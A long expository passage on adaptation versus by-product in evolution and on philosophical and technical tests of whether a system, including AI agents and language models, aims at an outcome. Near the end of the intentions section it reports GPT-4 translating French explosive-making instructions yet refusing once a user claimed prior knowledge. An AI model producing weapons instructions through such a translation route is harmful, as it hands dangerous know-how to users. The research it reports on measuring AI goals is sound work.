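Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, both properties spread together, but only pumping causes the extra offspring. Similarly, a gene can have two effects, one helpful and one useless or harmful, and selection for the helpful effect spreads both. A gene can also spread because it sits close to a favoured gene on the same chromosome, which biologists call hitchhiking.

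Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for doing X if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused X. The definition depends on the trait's history rather than its present usefulness. Sober and Wilson use *adaptive* for a trait that helps its bearers survive and reproduce now. A taste for sugar is an adaptation that may no longer be adaptive, and the flying fish's fall is adaptive but not an adaptation.

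Sober and Wilson also take from Williams the rule that an adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level. Earthworms might make a meadow flourish, but that effect would be an adaptation of the meadow only if meadows had competed as units. Similarly, a large human population may help humanity survive without being humanity's adaptation for survival.

### By-products and borrowed traits

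In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of ignoring this distinction. They said these colleagues divided an organism into separate traits, invented a purpose for each, and proposed another purpose if the first one failed. They also accused them of treating a plausible story as evidence, and compared them to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

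Their main image came from St Mark's in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a corner, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had put the spaces there for the mosaics. In fact, anyone who sets a dome on arches gets them whether they want them or not. (A reader of the London Review of Books pointed out that architects call these particular spaces pendentives.)

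The red colour of blood is a biological spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, and it happens to absorb light in a way that makes it look red. A breeding experiment seems to have produced several more spandrels. Over about forty years, Russian researchers bred some thirty generations of silver foxes for tameness alone, and the foxes also tended to have floppy ears, short curly tails and white patches. Some of these traits may be older than the experiment, though. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the foxes came from fur-farm stock in which some of the traits had already appeared.

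Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended explanations by adaptation, replied that there could be no spandrels without arches, and that somebody did choose the arches. This is true, but it doesn't help us decide whether a given trait is more like a spandrel or an arch. More usefully, the biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the same magazine that by-products can explain a colour that does nothing, but don't explain well why so many different animals match their backgrounds. As Paley saw, the more closely a trait's details suit a task, the harder it is to believe that they arose for some other reason.

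By-products can become useful, and adaptations can take on new uses. In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word *exaptation* for a feature that helps its bearers now but was not selected for its present use. People read, for example, with eyes and brains that evolved long before anyone invented writing.

Feathers are the usual example, because they probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly. They also show why there may be no single answer to which of a trait's effects were selected for. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) argue in *Sex and Death* that flight explains the number of feathers today as much as warmth does. Once feathers helped animals fly, selection could favour shapes that did it better, so a wing feather's general structure might be an exaptation and its outline an adaptation for flight. A trait can also lose a use. New Zealand had no native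 land mammals except bats before people arrived, and many of its birds stopped using flight to escape predators.

### Activity and function in the human genome

Many philosophers define function by this kind of history. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the *selected-effects* account from the 1970s on. It defines a trait's function as the effect that caused selection to favour it. A heart that is too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a rival account that defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. On that account, heart sounds have a function in a system for diagnosing disease.

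A public dispute over the difference between an effect and a function began in 2012, when ENCODE, a large international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. Only 1% to 2% of the genome carries instructions for making proteins. Newspapers reported that the finding disproved the idea of "junk DNA", which holds that most of our DNA does nothing useful.

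ENCODE's researchers counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in a reproducible biochemical event in at least one type of cell, for example if the cell copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it. But cells copy much DNA by accident, and proteins stick to many sequences that happen to resemble their proper targets. In 2013 Dan Graur and colleagues objected that by this reasoning the heart's functions would include adding 300 grams to a person's weight.

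We can find out which DNA matters to survival by looking at how fast it changes. Mutations occur everywhere, but those that damage something important tend to disappear along with their carriers. Important sequences therefore change more slowly over millions of years than sequences where mutations make no difference. Chris Rands and colleagues used this method in 2014 to estimate that selection is preserving about 8% of the human genome.

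A rough calculation points the same way. A child is born with about 70 new mutations. If 80% of the genome were functional, 56 of them would fall in functional DNA. Suppose one in ten of those does harm, so that the average child has 5.6 new harmful mutations. If they occur independently, the share of children with none at all is

*e*<sup>−5.6</sup> ≈ 0.0037,

or about one in 270. Parents would need some 540 children to have two who were free of new damage. If only 8% of the genome is functional, the same calculation gives between three and four children. The real requirement is less severe, because one death can remove several harmful mutations at once, but the gap is very wide. In 2017 Graur used a more careful version of the argument to conclude that no more than a quarter of the genome can be functional.

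Slow evolutionary change is also an imperfect test of function, since it can miss DNA that became useful only recently. Members of ENCODE acknowledged in 2014 that biochemical and evolutionary methods give very different estimates of how much DNA is functional, and argued that each method is useful. Their catalogue is a valuable list of what DNA does, but it was a mistake to announce all of that activity as "functional", a word most people take to refer to what DNA is for.

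### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought the problem was much more fundamental. In *Against Darwinism*, he asks what a frog is snapping at when it catches a fly. If nearly all the small black dots around a frog are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at black dots will eat equally well and leave equally many offspring. Did selection favour catching flies or catching dots?

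A breeder's intentions determine which trait she is selecting for. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she intends. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor concludes that when two properties always occur together, nothing determines which one it selects for. He and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a 2010 book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*.

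Sober sets out their reasoning in steps, for a trait T and a second trait T\* that exactly the same animals have:

1. If there was selection for T and not for T\*, certain claims must be true about what would have happened if the two had come apart.
2. Those claims could be true only if selection were a mind that chose between the traits, or if there were laws about which traits selection favours.
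3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances.

It would follow that there is never selection for one such trait without the other, even in the case of pumping and thumping.

Sober argues that biology has general laws. The pull of gravity on the Earth depends on the positions of the Sun, the Moon and everything else, but there are still laws of gravity. One of his biological examples comes from Fisher. Suppose a population has 200 males and 100 females, who mate at random and produce 600 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average three offspring and females six. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren. In any species that meets these conditions, there will be selection for producing daughters.

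His main reply, a simpler one he had already made in Sober (2008), *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, is that "selection for" is a causal idea. Selection for T means that having T caused animals to survive and reproduce better. That can be true of T and false of T\* even if no animal has ever had one without the other, just as the balls in the toy move because of their size and not their colour.

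Ned Block and Kitcher gave a similar answer to the book. According to Sober, they took Fodor's argument to imply that no science can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Kitcher and Coyne had earlier written in the London Review of Books that if all the paler polar bears happened to be born on a Thursday, nobody would think there had been selection for being born on Thursdays.

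In *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith suggests starting with a single death. One gene gives an animal both a badly camouflaged coat and an oddly coloured internal organ. A predator spots the coat and eats the animal. The organ's colour did not contribute to the death. The same can be true of a thousand such deaths, and the selection consists only of those deaths.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never denied such facts about causes, only that natural selection could distinguish the cause from a trait that accompanies it. Godfrey-Smith answers that selection for a trait requires nothing beyond those causal facts, and he seems to be right. If the coat colour caused the difference in survival, there was selection for the coat colour.

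Some difficulty remains when one property works through another. Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, replied that we could dye some bears green and see whether they did worse. This would separate the effect of whiteness from that of warm fur, but not from that of matching the surroundings, because a green bear on snow is neither white nor well matched. Lewens didn't see this as a problem, because white bears match the snow *by* being white, so there was selection for both. Coyne and Kitcher likewise accept that biologists can't make every distinction, but think biologists can make the important ones.

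Fodor asks whether selection favoured people who really care about their children's flourishing or people who care only about spreading their genes, which matters for judging evolution as a designer. The causal reply partly answers him. Constantly calculating one's fitness would take far too much effort, as Cannell pointed out, so selection could favour people who simply loved their children. But an attachment to one's own children and an attachment to any baby one has nursed from birth may almost always have led ancestral parents to do the same things with the same effort. If so, selection would not have favoured one over the other. We could still learn which attachment people have from how they treat adopted babies, but we couldn't call one the motive that was selected for and the other a mistake.

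Rosenberg (2013) draws a more radical conclusion from Fodor, that there is no definite fact about what mental states are about. That conclusion doesn't seem necessary, since a history of selection need not be the only thing that fixes what someone wants. In *The natures of selection*, Lewens (2010) raises a separate problem for Sober. He argues that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness, so any account of selection will be partly arbitrary. That may be a problem for a general theory, but it doesn't mean that blood was selected for its colour as much as for its ability to carry oxygen.

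### How biologists test the claim

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) stresses that a claim of adaptation is a claim about the past. He thinks the best evidence comes from comparing species and from analysing how precisely and economically a trait performs its supposed function, often using experiments.

Comparison is most persuasive when distantly related species have evolved the same trait independently. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles, sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but each group separately evolved much the same streamlined shape. They all had to swim fast, which suggests that the shape was selected for its effect on swimming. Ten closely related species with the same shape would be much weaker evidence, because they might all have inherited it from one ancestor.

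Comparing species can also refute a claim about what a trait was selected for. The skull of a newborn mammal consists of separate plates with flexible joints, which let the head squeeze through the birth canal. People in Darwin's time admired these joints as a beautiful adaptation for birth. Darwin agreed that they help and may be indispensable, but he pointed out that young birds and reptiles have them too, and need only get out of a broken egg. He inferred that the joints arose from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them. Gould and Vrba cite the case as an exaptation.

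Experimenters can separate traits that always occur together in nature. Sober suggests asking how animals would fare if we silenced their hearts without stopping the pumping, or the reverse. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Fodor doubted that selection could distinguish big tails from colourful ones if peahens had only ever met tails that were both. Malte Andersson had already tested tail length separately from colour, using long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya. He cut the tails of some males short and glued the pieces onto others. As a control, he cut some tails and glued them back at their original length. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests. Their colours had not changed, so length itself must have mattered to the females.

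Where nobody can alter the trait, biologists can measure selection in the field and use statistics to separate traits that are imperfectly correlated. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published the standard method in 1983. Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.8. After a hard winter, the survivors' average is 0.5 standard deviations above the original population's on the first trait and 0.4 above on the second. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the direct effects of the two traits on survival. Each observed shift combines a trait's own effect with the effect of its companion:

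0.5 = *b*₁ + 0.8*b*₂

0.4 = 0.8*b*₁ + *b*₂

The solution is *b*₁ = 0.5 and *b*₂ = 0. So there was selection of high values of both traits, but selection for high values of only the first. If the correlation were 1, the two shifts would be equal and the two equations identical, so we could not tell from the data which trait mattered. This is Fodor's case, and resolving it requires an experiment or some knowledge of how the traits work.

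The two measures can even have opposite signs. In 1977 a drought killed about 85% of the medium ground finches on Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. The survivors had wider beaks on average than the birds that died. But when Trevor Price and colleagues allowed for body size and beak depth, they found that a wider beak had reduced a bird's chance of survival. Average width had increased only because birds with wider beaks also tended to have larger bodies and deeper beaks.

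Such figures depend on measuring the right traits, and they describe present selection. Symons warns that counting offspring can be badly misleading about what a trait is for. If fever helps to fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than average, because they were the most seriously ill. We can also learn that the lens of the eye focuses light without counting the children of short-sighted people.

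### Majerus's moths

The peppered moth allows a more direct test because selection on its colour happened recently and then reversed. *The peppered moth story is solid* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) explains that the light and dark forms differ by a single gene, and one copy of the dark version is enough to make a moth black. The dark form went from very rare to nearly 100% in some polluted parts of nineteenth-century England.

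In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths and counted how many he recaptured. In a sooty wood near Birmingham he recaptured 27.5% of the dark moths and 13% of the light ones. In a clean wood in Dorset the figures were 6.3% and 12.5%. Critics later objected that he had released too many moths in one place and had put them on tree trunks in daylight, whereas moths normally choose their own resting places at night.

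Michael Majerus, a geneticist at Cambridge, designed an experiment to meet these objections. Over six years he released 4,864 moths in his garden, a few at a time. He put them in net sleeves around branches at dusk, so that they could settle overnight, and removed the nets before dawn. A few hours later he checked which moths had gone. He also watched through binoculars and saw nine species of bird eating the moths. Bats might also have taken more of one form than the other, so he tested them separately and found that they took both equally.

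Majerus died in 2009, and Laurence Cook and colleagues published the results in 2012. In the clean air of Cambridgeshire, a dark moth was about 9% less likely than a light one to survive each day. At that rate, a group of dark moths would have about 52% (0.91<sup>7</sup>) as many survivors after a week as an equally large group of light ones. Over roughly the study period, the dark form's share of the local population fell from about 12% to under 2%.

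This is unusually good evidence of selection for camouflage. Majerus watched the birds, which rules out dark moths disappearing for some unrelated reason, such as poorer health. The reversal also counts against hidden advantages, because a gene that simply made dark moths hardier should have kept helping them after the soot was gone. Hardly any human trait has comparable evidence.

### When to trust evolved design

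Doctors and engineers often have to decide whether to interfere with a trait before anyone has tested it this thoroughly. In their 2009 essay *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a rule for such cases. Someone who wants to improve a human trait should first ask why we haven't already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

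Conditions may have changed since a trait evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. A drug that made people think faster by burning more sugar might have been dangerous when food was scarce, but could be worth taking for someone with plenty of food.

Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. Selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful at the time, so it may never reach a better design. Williams lists some resulting errors in the human body, including the crossing of the airway and the food passage, which makes choking possible. A surgeon can use materials and make changes that were never available to selection.

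The rule works best for adaptations. A by-product, such as the colour of blood, was not itself selected over alternatives, so its existence gives us little reason to think that changing it would do harm. If a trait is an adaptation for something we no longer need, the hidden harm from changing it may be acceptable.

Bostrom and Sandberg's remaining answer is that evolution's standard differs from ours. Even if selection had built the best possible machine for surviving and reproducing, we might still want to change it, because most people value other things more than their inclusive fitness. The contraceptive pill, for example, is a very bad modification by evolution's standard. It interferes with a system that selection has shaped over millions of years, and people take it because it stops that system from working.

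## How to test whether a system aims at an outcome

People can tell us what they are trying to do, although they sometimes lie or deceive themselves. With a recommender or natural selection, we have to infer any aim from what it does or how it works internally. An aim here doesn't require a mind, just as Sosa allows hearts and thermostats to have aims.

### Removing the system

The simplest test is to imagine removing the system or scrambling its parts at random. If an outcome G would then be much lower, the system counts as optimising for G.

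Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, puts a number on this idea. We rank all the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the supposed goal, and find the fraction *p* that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(1/*p*).

An outcome scores 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 random choices would match or beat it, because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. Each extra bit halves that fraction.

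Suppose the video service's recommender picks one series out of 1,024, a Korean drama that is the best of them for viewing time. Then *p* is 1/1,024, and the choice scores 10 bits for viewing time. If the drama is also the fourth best for teaching a language, *p* for teaching is 4/1,024, and the same choice scores 8 bits. The recommender never measured learning, so a system can score highly for a side effect.

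The score also depends on what we compare the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default set of probabilities for what would happen if the system did nothing or took a standard action. If an editor had already cut the list to the 16 most popular series, picking the best of them would score only 4 bits.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that something was optimising. One reader objected that this depends on which optimisers might be present. If we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against there being one, even though chance would rarely produce it. The objection is right because, as with the sperm banks, we need to compare how probable the observation is under each theory.

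### A lid, a liver and a Go player

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to the removal test in 2018. One is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. The lid passes the test for keeping the water in, because without it the water would spill or evaporate, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose.

Yudkowsky could exclude the lid, because he describes something as optimisation only when no simpler description will do. If a coin always lands heads, he says, we can just say so, without adding that it wants to. Filan's other example, his own liver, is too complicated to exclude so easily. He would die and earn nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer. It therefore passes the test for raising his bank balance, although its functions are to break down toxins and make proteins and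 substances needed for digestion.

One reader pointed out that real optimisers produced both the lid and the liver, and suggested describing such things in the test only as "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan replied that natural selection would then seem to be downstream of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, which isn't right. There would be no hotels if humans had not evolved, so anyone who credits selection with eight billion people only because they would not exist without it has to credit it with their hotels too.

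In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described a case that goes wrong in the other direction. He is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays really badly or vanishes. Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 95% chance. Removing Filan would then raise his side's chance by 35 percentage points, but he is obviously not trying to lose.

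Passing the removal test is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for aiming at an outcome. The lid and the liver pass without aiming at one, and the Go player fails even though he aims to win.

### Returning after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls a whole system an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

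One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls are different, because moving one of them while they are all in motion changes where they come to rest. A satellite also doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

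The bottle's lid fails Flint's test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the set of target states is no smaller than the set of starting states. A drop that gets out also doesn't go back in. The Go player passes, at least against a weaker opponent, because he can steer towards a win from many positions and recover from surprises.

A person working to make money forms an optimising system together with the rest of the economy, since she can overcome many obstacles. Flint declines to say whether her liver does the optimising. He thinks that is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is reasonable for a tree, which has no separate part in charge of its growth, but designers often need to know which component to change. Flint's idea of *retargetability* may help them. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place,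 so the robot's goal depends on the memory's contents. It is hard to imagine a small change to the person's liver that would make her pursue something other than money.

By Flint's test, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts as a weak optimising system. Flint accepts this because he thinks optimisation is a matter of degree and doesn't require an intention. But his test therefore identifies the states in which things reliably end up, including some that nobody aims at.

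### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

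0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the experimenters make the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the new floor, will start choosing left.

The experimenters can also find out whether the mouse wants to be on a particular square for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it wanted to be on that square only to get cheese.

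The Go player passes this test for winning, because he would play differently if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. The liver fails the test for the bank balance, because it would work the same way even if banks began to fine healthy customers. The recommender would drop the Korean dramas if they stopped adding viewing minutes, but it would keep them if they only stopped teaching anyone Korean.

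The lid also fails the test, but its makers would have designed it differently if that shape had let water out. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a heater begins to cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, because these usually need retraining to adapt to a new environment. Including the creation process still doesn't make money an aim of the liver. Livers evolved long before there were banks, so the way banks work could not have influenced their design.

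The results depend on what the experimenters choose to measure. For example, if they leave the cheese out of their model, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The proof that the method gives correct answers assumes that agents always choose the best option available, but real mice and people don't always do so.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for intention by supposing that the outcome would happen anyway. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

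In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys someone else's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were certain to pay him anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would do both. By this test, neither of Knobe's chairmen intended the effect on the environment.

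People often act for several reasons at once, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. Suppose the video service's founders value the advertising income from Korean dramas at 5 and their users' learning at 4, and the dramas cost 2, so showing them is worth 5 + 4 − 2 = 7.

- If the income were guaranteed without the dramas, cancelling them would be worth 5.
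- If the learning were guaranteed, cancelling would be worth 4.
- If both were guaranteed, cancelling would be worth 9.

Cancelling the dramas would be at least as good for the founders as showing them only if both outcomes were guaranteed anyway, so the founders intended both. If users also pick up some Korean recipes, that is a side effect, because the founders don't care about it.

This version of the definition uses the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Filan's Go player believes that the result depends on his moves. If he wants only to win, a guaranteed win would make careless moves just as good, so he meets the definition. The lid and the liver have no beliefs, but Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which we guarantee the outcome and check whether the system changes what it does. The lid stays as it was if we put a second seal under it, and the liver works as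 before if its owner wins the lottery, so neither meets this version.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Developers had trained one AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, this player still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another player, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when it could get the coin at the start.

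They also tested GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

The same method gave a strange result with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. The test works only if we can guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that matters.

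### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

These tests give a yes or a no, but in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure the degree to which behaviour is goal-directed. They start from Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For a chosen goal, they predict how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. They then take the level that best fits the system's actual behaviour and score how much better its prediction does than random guessing.

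Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the side with the cheese. Its average logarithm is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

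Easier goals give lower scores. If there is cheese behind one of four doors and the mouse always finds it, the mouse scores ln 4, or 1.39. If there is cheese behind two of the doors and the mouse picks each equally often, it scores ln 2, or 0.69. If there is cheese behind all four doors, it scores 0, because it would get cheese whatever it did.

The lid can do only one thing, so it scores 0. The liver would probably score well for its owner's bank balance, because we can predict quite a lot of its behaviour by assuming that it does whatever keeps its owner earning. A theorem proved by MacDermott and colleagues helps to explain this. If the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, it must score at least as highly for health as for money. The theorem doesn't lower the score for money, but it gives us a reason to check nearer effects before we conclude that a system aims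 at a distant one.

In an ordinary game, a good Go player would score highly for winning. But if the model includes Shin, random moves would bring him into the game and so win more often than the player's careful ones. A signed version of the measure, which MacDermott and colleagues mention but don't adopt, would then give the player a negative score, as if he were trying to lose.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a different problem. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that is desperate for cheese scores 0 however it behaves, so we can't conclude from the score that it doesn't want cheese. They note that a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues might avoid such problems. The method first measures what a system can do, and then how fully the system uses those abilities for a given task.

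They also ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a measure shows only how well a model fits a system. That seems too strong. People do have to choose which goals to compare, but their choice doesn't affect whether the mouse changes direction when someone moves the cheese.

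### Natural selection

We can run the same tests on natural selection for two possible aims: a large population and the spread of types that leave more offspring than their rivals.

If genes had never affected who survived and reproduced, there would be no humans. Selection therefore passes the removal test for a large human population, and also for Holiday Inns, which would not exist without humans. It also passes for the spread of types that out-reproduce their rivals, since those types would have no tendency to spread without selection.

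Flint's test gives an odd result for the imaginary gene A, which gave its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers while shrinking the whole population. Wherever the gene starts, and however many non-carriers someone adds along the way, A takes over and the animals die out. The population is an optimising system for extinction by Flint's definition, because extinction is a small target that it reaches from many starting points despite disturbances. Yet nobody would say that selection was aiming at extinction.

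Changing the consequences is more informative. Suppose A helps the population instead, so that everyone leaves more offspring as it spreads, but carriers still leave 10% more than non-carriers. The population now grows faster and faster, but A spreads at the same rate as before. If we instead give carriers 10% fewer offspring than non-carriers, A dwindles, even if its spread would have greatly helped the population. Selection therefore favours variants whose carriers leave more offspring than their rivals, whatever the effect on the population's total.

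Guaranteeing the outcome leads to the same conclusion. Grafen's simulation fixed the population size, and the favoured gene still spread. But selection stops if a breeder keeps the same number of young from every animal, because no type can then out-reproduce another.

Suppose a biologist applies MacDermott and colleagues' measure to ten contests between pairs of genes. The gene with the higher expected number of offspring wins every contest, and in eight of them it is also the gene that leads to a larger population. As with the two mice, the goal of out-reproducing rivals scores 0.69 and the goal of a large population scores 0.19. If the winner had led to a larger population in all ten contests, both goals would have scored 0.69.

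| System and possible aim | Remove it | Disturb it | Change the consequences | Guarantee the outcome | Predict from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid: keeping water in | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Liver: a high bank balance | Yes | No verdict | No | No | Probably yes |
| Go player: winning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model leaves out Shin |
| Natural selection: a large population | Yes, for humans | Not in general | No | No | Weakly |
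| Natural selection: spreading types that out-reproduce their rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests that change the consequences or guarantee the outcome give sensible results in every row. They count against Cannell's view if his view is that selection aimed at large numbers. But they don't show that selection plans, since TekhneMakre's program for designing computer chips would also pass them.

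The conclusion about numbers applies to selection among individuals, but Muir selected whole cages of hens, so he would have bred different hens if a cage's output had depended on different traits.

### Agents that are mistaken

The hidden Go master causes trouble because the player is wrong about his situation. A reader of Filan's post gave a starker example. Alice has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys paintings instead. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it often. If we judge her only by what she causes, we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

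To avoid this mistake, we have to judge Alice's actions by what she believes. The reader saw two ways to do this. We could suppose that everyone starts from the same reasonable assumptions, but then anyone with unusual ones will look foolish. Or we could try to discover Alice's own beliefs, which the reader considered the central difficulty.

Kenton and colleagues' test partly avoids this problem by letting the agent learn about the change. We could tell Alice the truth and see whether she stops. But if she doesn't believe us, she will go on pressing, and we won't learn what she is aiming at. Alexis Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap between an agent's picture of the world and the real world limits what an observer can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

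People can aim at an outcome and still do something that prevents it, because they hold a false belief. For example, a couple who take a quack fertility tonic that makes them sterile are still trying to have children. Natural selection has no beliefs, so it can't be mistaken in this way.

### Looking inside

Filan thinks a good definition of optimisation should refer to how a system works internally, mainly because people would want to know whether a program is a dangerous optimiser before running it. He can already recognise some optimisation methods this way, because he can see that each step slightly improves the objective. But when he later reviewed his lid and liver examples, he knew of no general definition of this kind.

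Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tried to combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a small language model navigate mazes written as text. They also trained probes, programs that read information from the model's internal activity, to recover the model's estimate of its own position and the goal's. The resulting maps were coarse but roughly right, and the model's moves broadly fitted them. Researchers can therefore compare a move with the model's own map as well as with the real maze, which is a first step towards testing agents that are mistaken about their surroundings.

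In the behavioural part of the experiment, the model always collected the key and reached the goal when the maze had a locked door. Someone who watched only these runs would have had no reason to think it collected keys for any purpose other than opening doors. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another set of mazes, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key, in 71.4% of runs instead of 75.5%.

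Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because there are many ways to implement the same goal. Their result is a good reason not to expect every system to store its goal in the same place. But their classifier used only fixed settings, while Arghal and colleagues' probes used the activity of a single model as it worked, so the classifier's failure is only weak evidence against the probes.

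Another approach is to grade several properties separately instead of giving a single verdict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI systems, describes a protocol that grades five: purpose, foresight, initiative, commitment over time and coherence. The grade for purpose depends partly on whether a system keeps its goal when someone tries to divert it. The Go player would score well on all five. Natural selection would score zero on foresight, however consistently it favours some types over others.

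We can also look inside natural selection, in a sense, by examining the births and deaths that make it up. A predator spots one moth and misses another. This event doesn't depend on how either moth's genes would affect the size of the population in a hundred generations. Filan's approach therefore leads to the same conclusion as the tests that change the consequences or guarantee the outcome.

### Processes that cannot be rerun

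Kenton and colleagues' method requires experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues say their measure can't be computed from observations alone. Nobody can rerun human evolution with different consequences, but there are several partial substitutes.

Sometimes the consequences of a trait change without an experimenter, as they did for the colour of peppered moths when soot arrived and again when it cleared. Both times, the mix of colours in the population shifted as we would expect if selection follows differences in survival.

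Biologists can also run selection on a small scale, and Wade's work with flour beetles is close to the experiment we would want for population size. Selecting whole groups for large populations produced much bigger populations than selecting them for small ones. When he let selection act only among individuals, the populations shrank sharply. This fits the view that selection works towards large numbers only when something selects on the total, though the experiment doesn't show how often human groups competed in this way.

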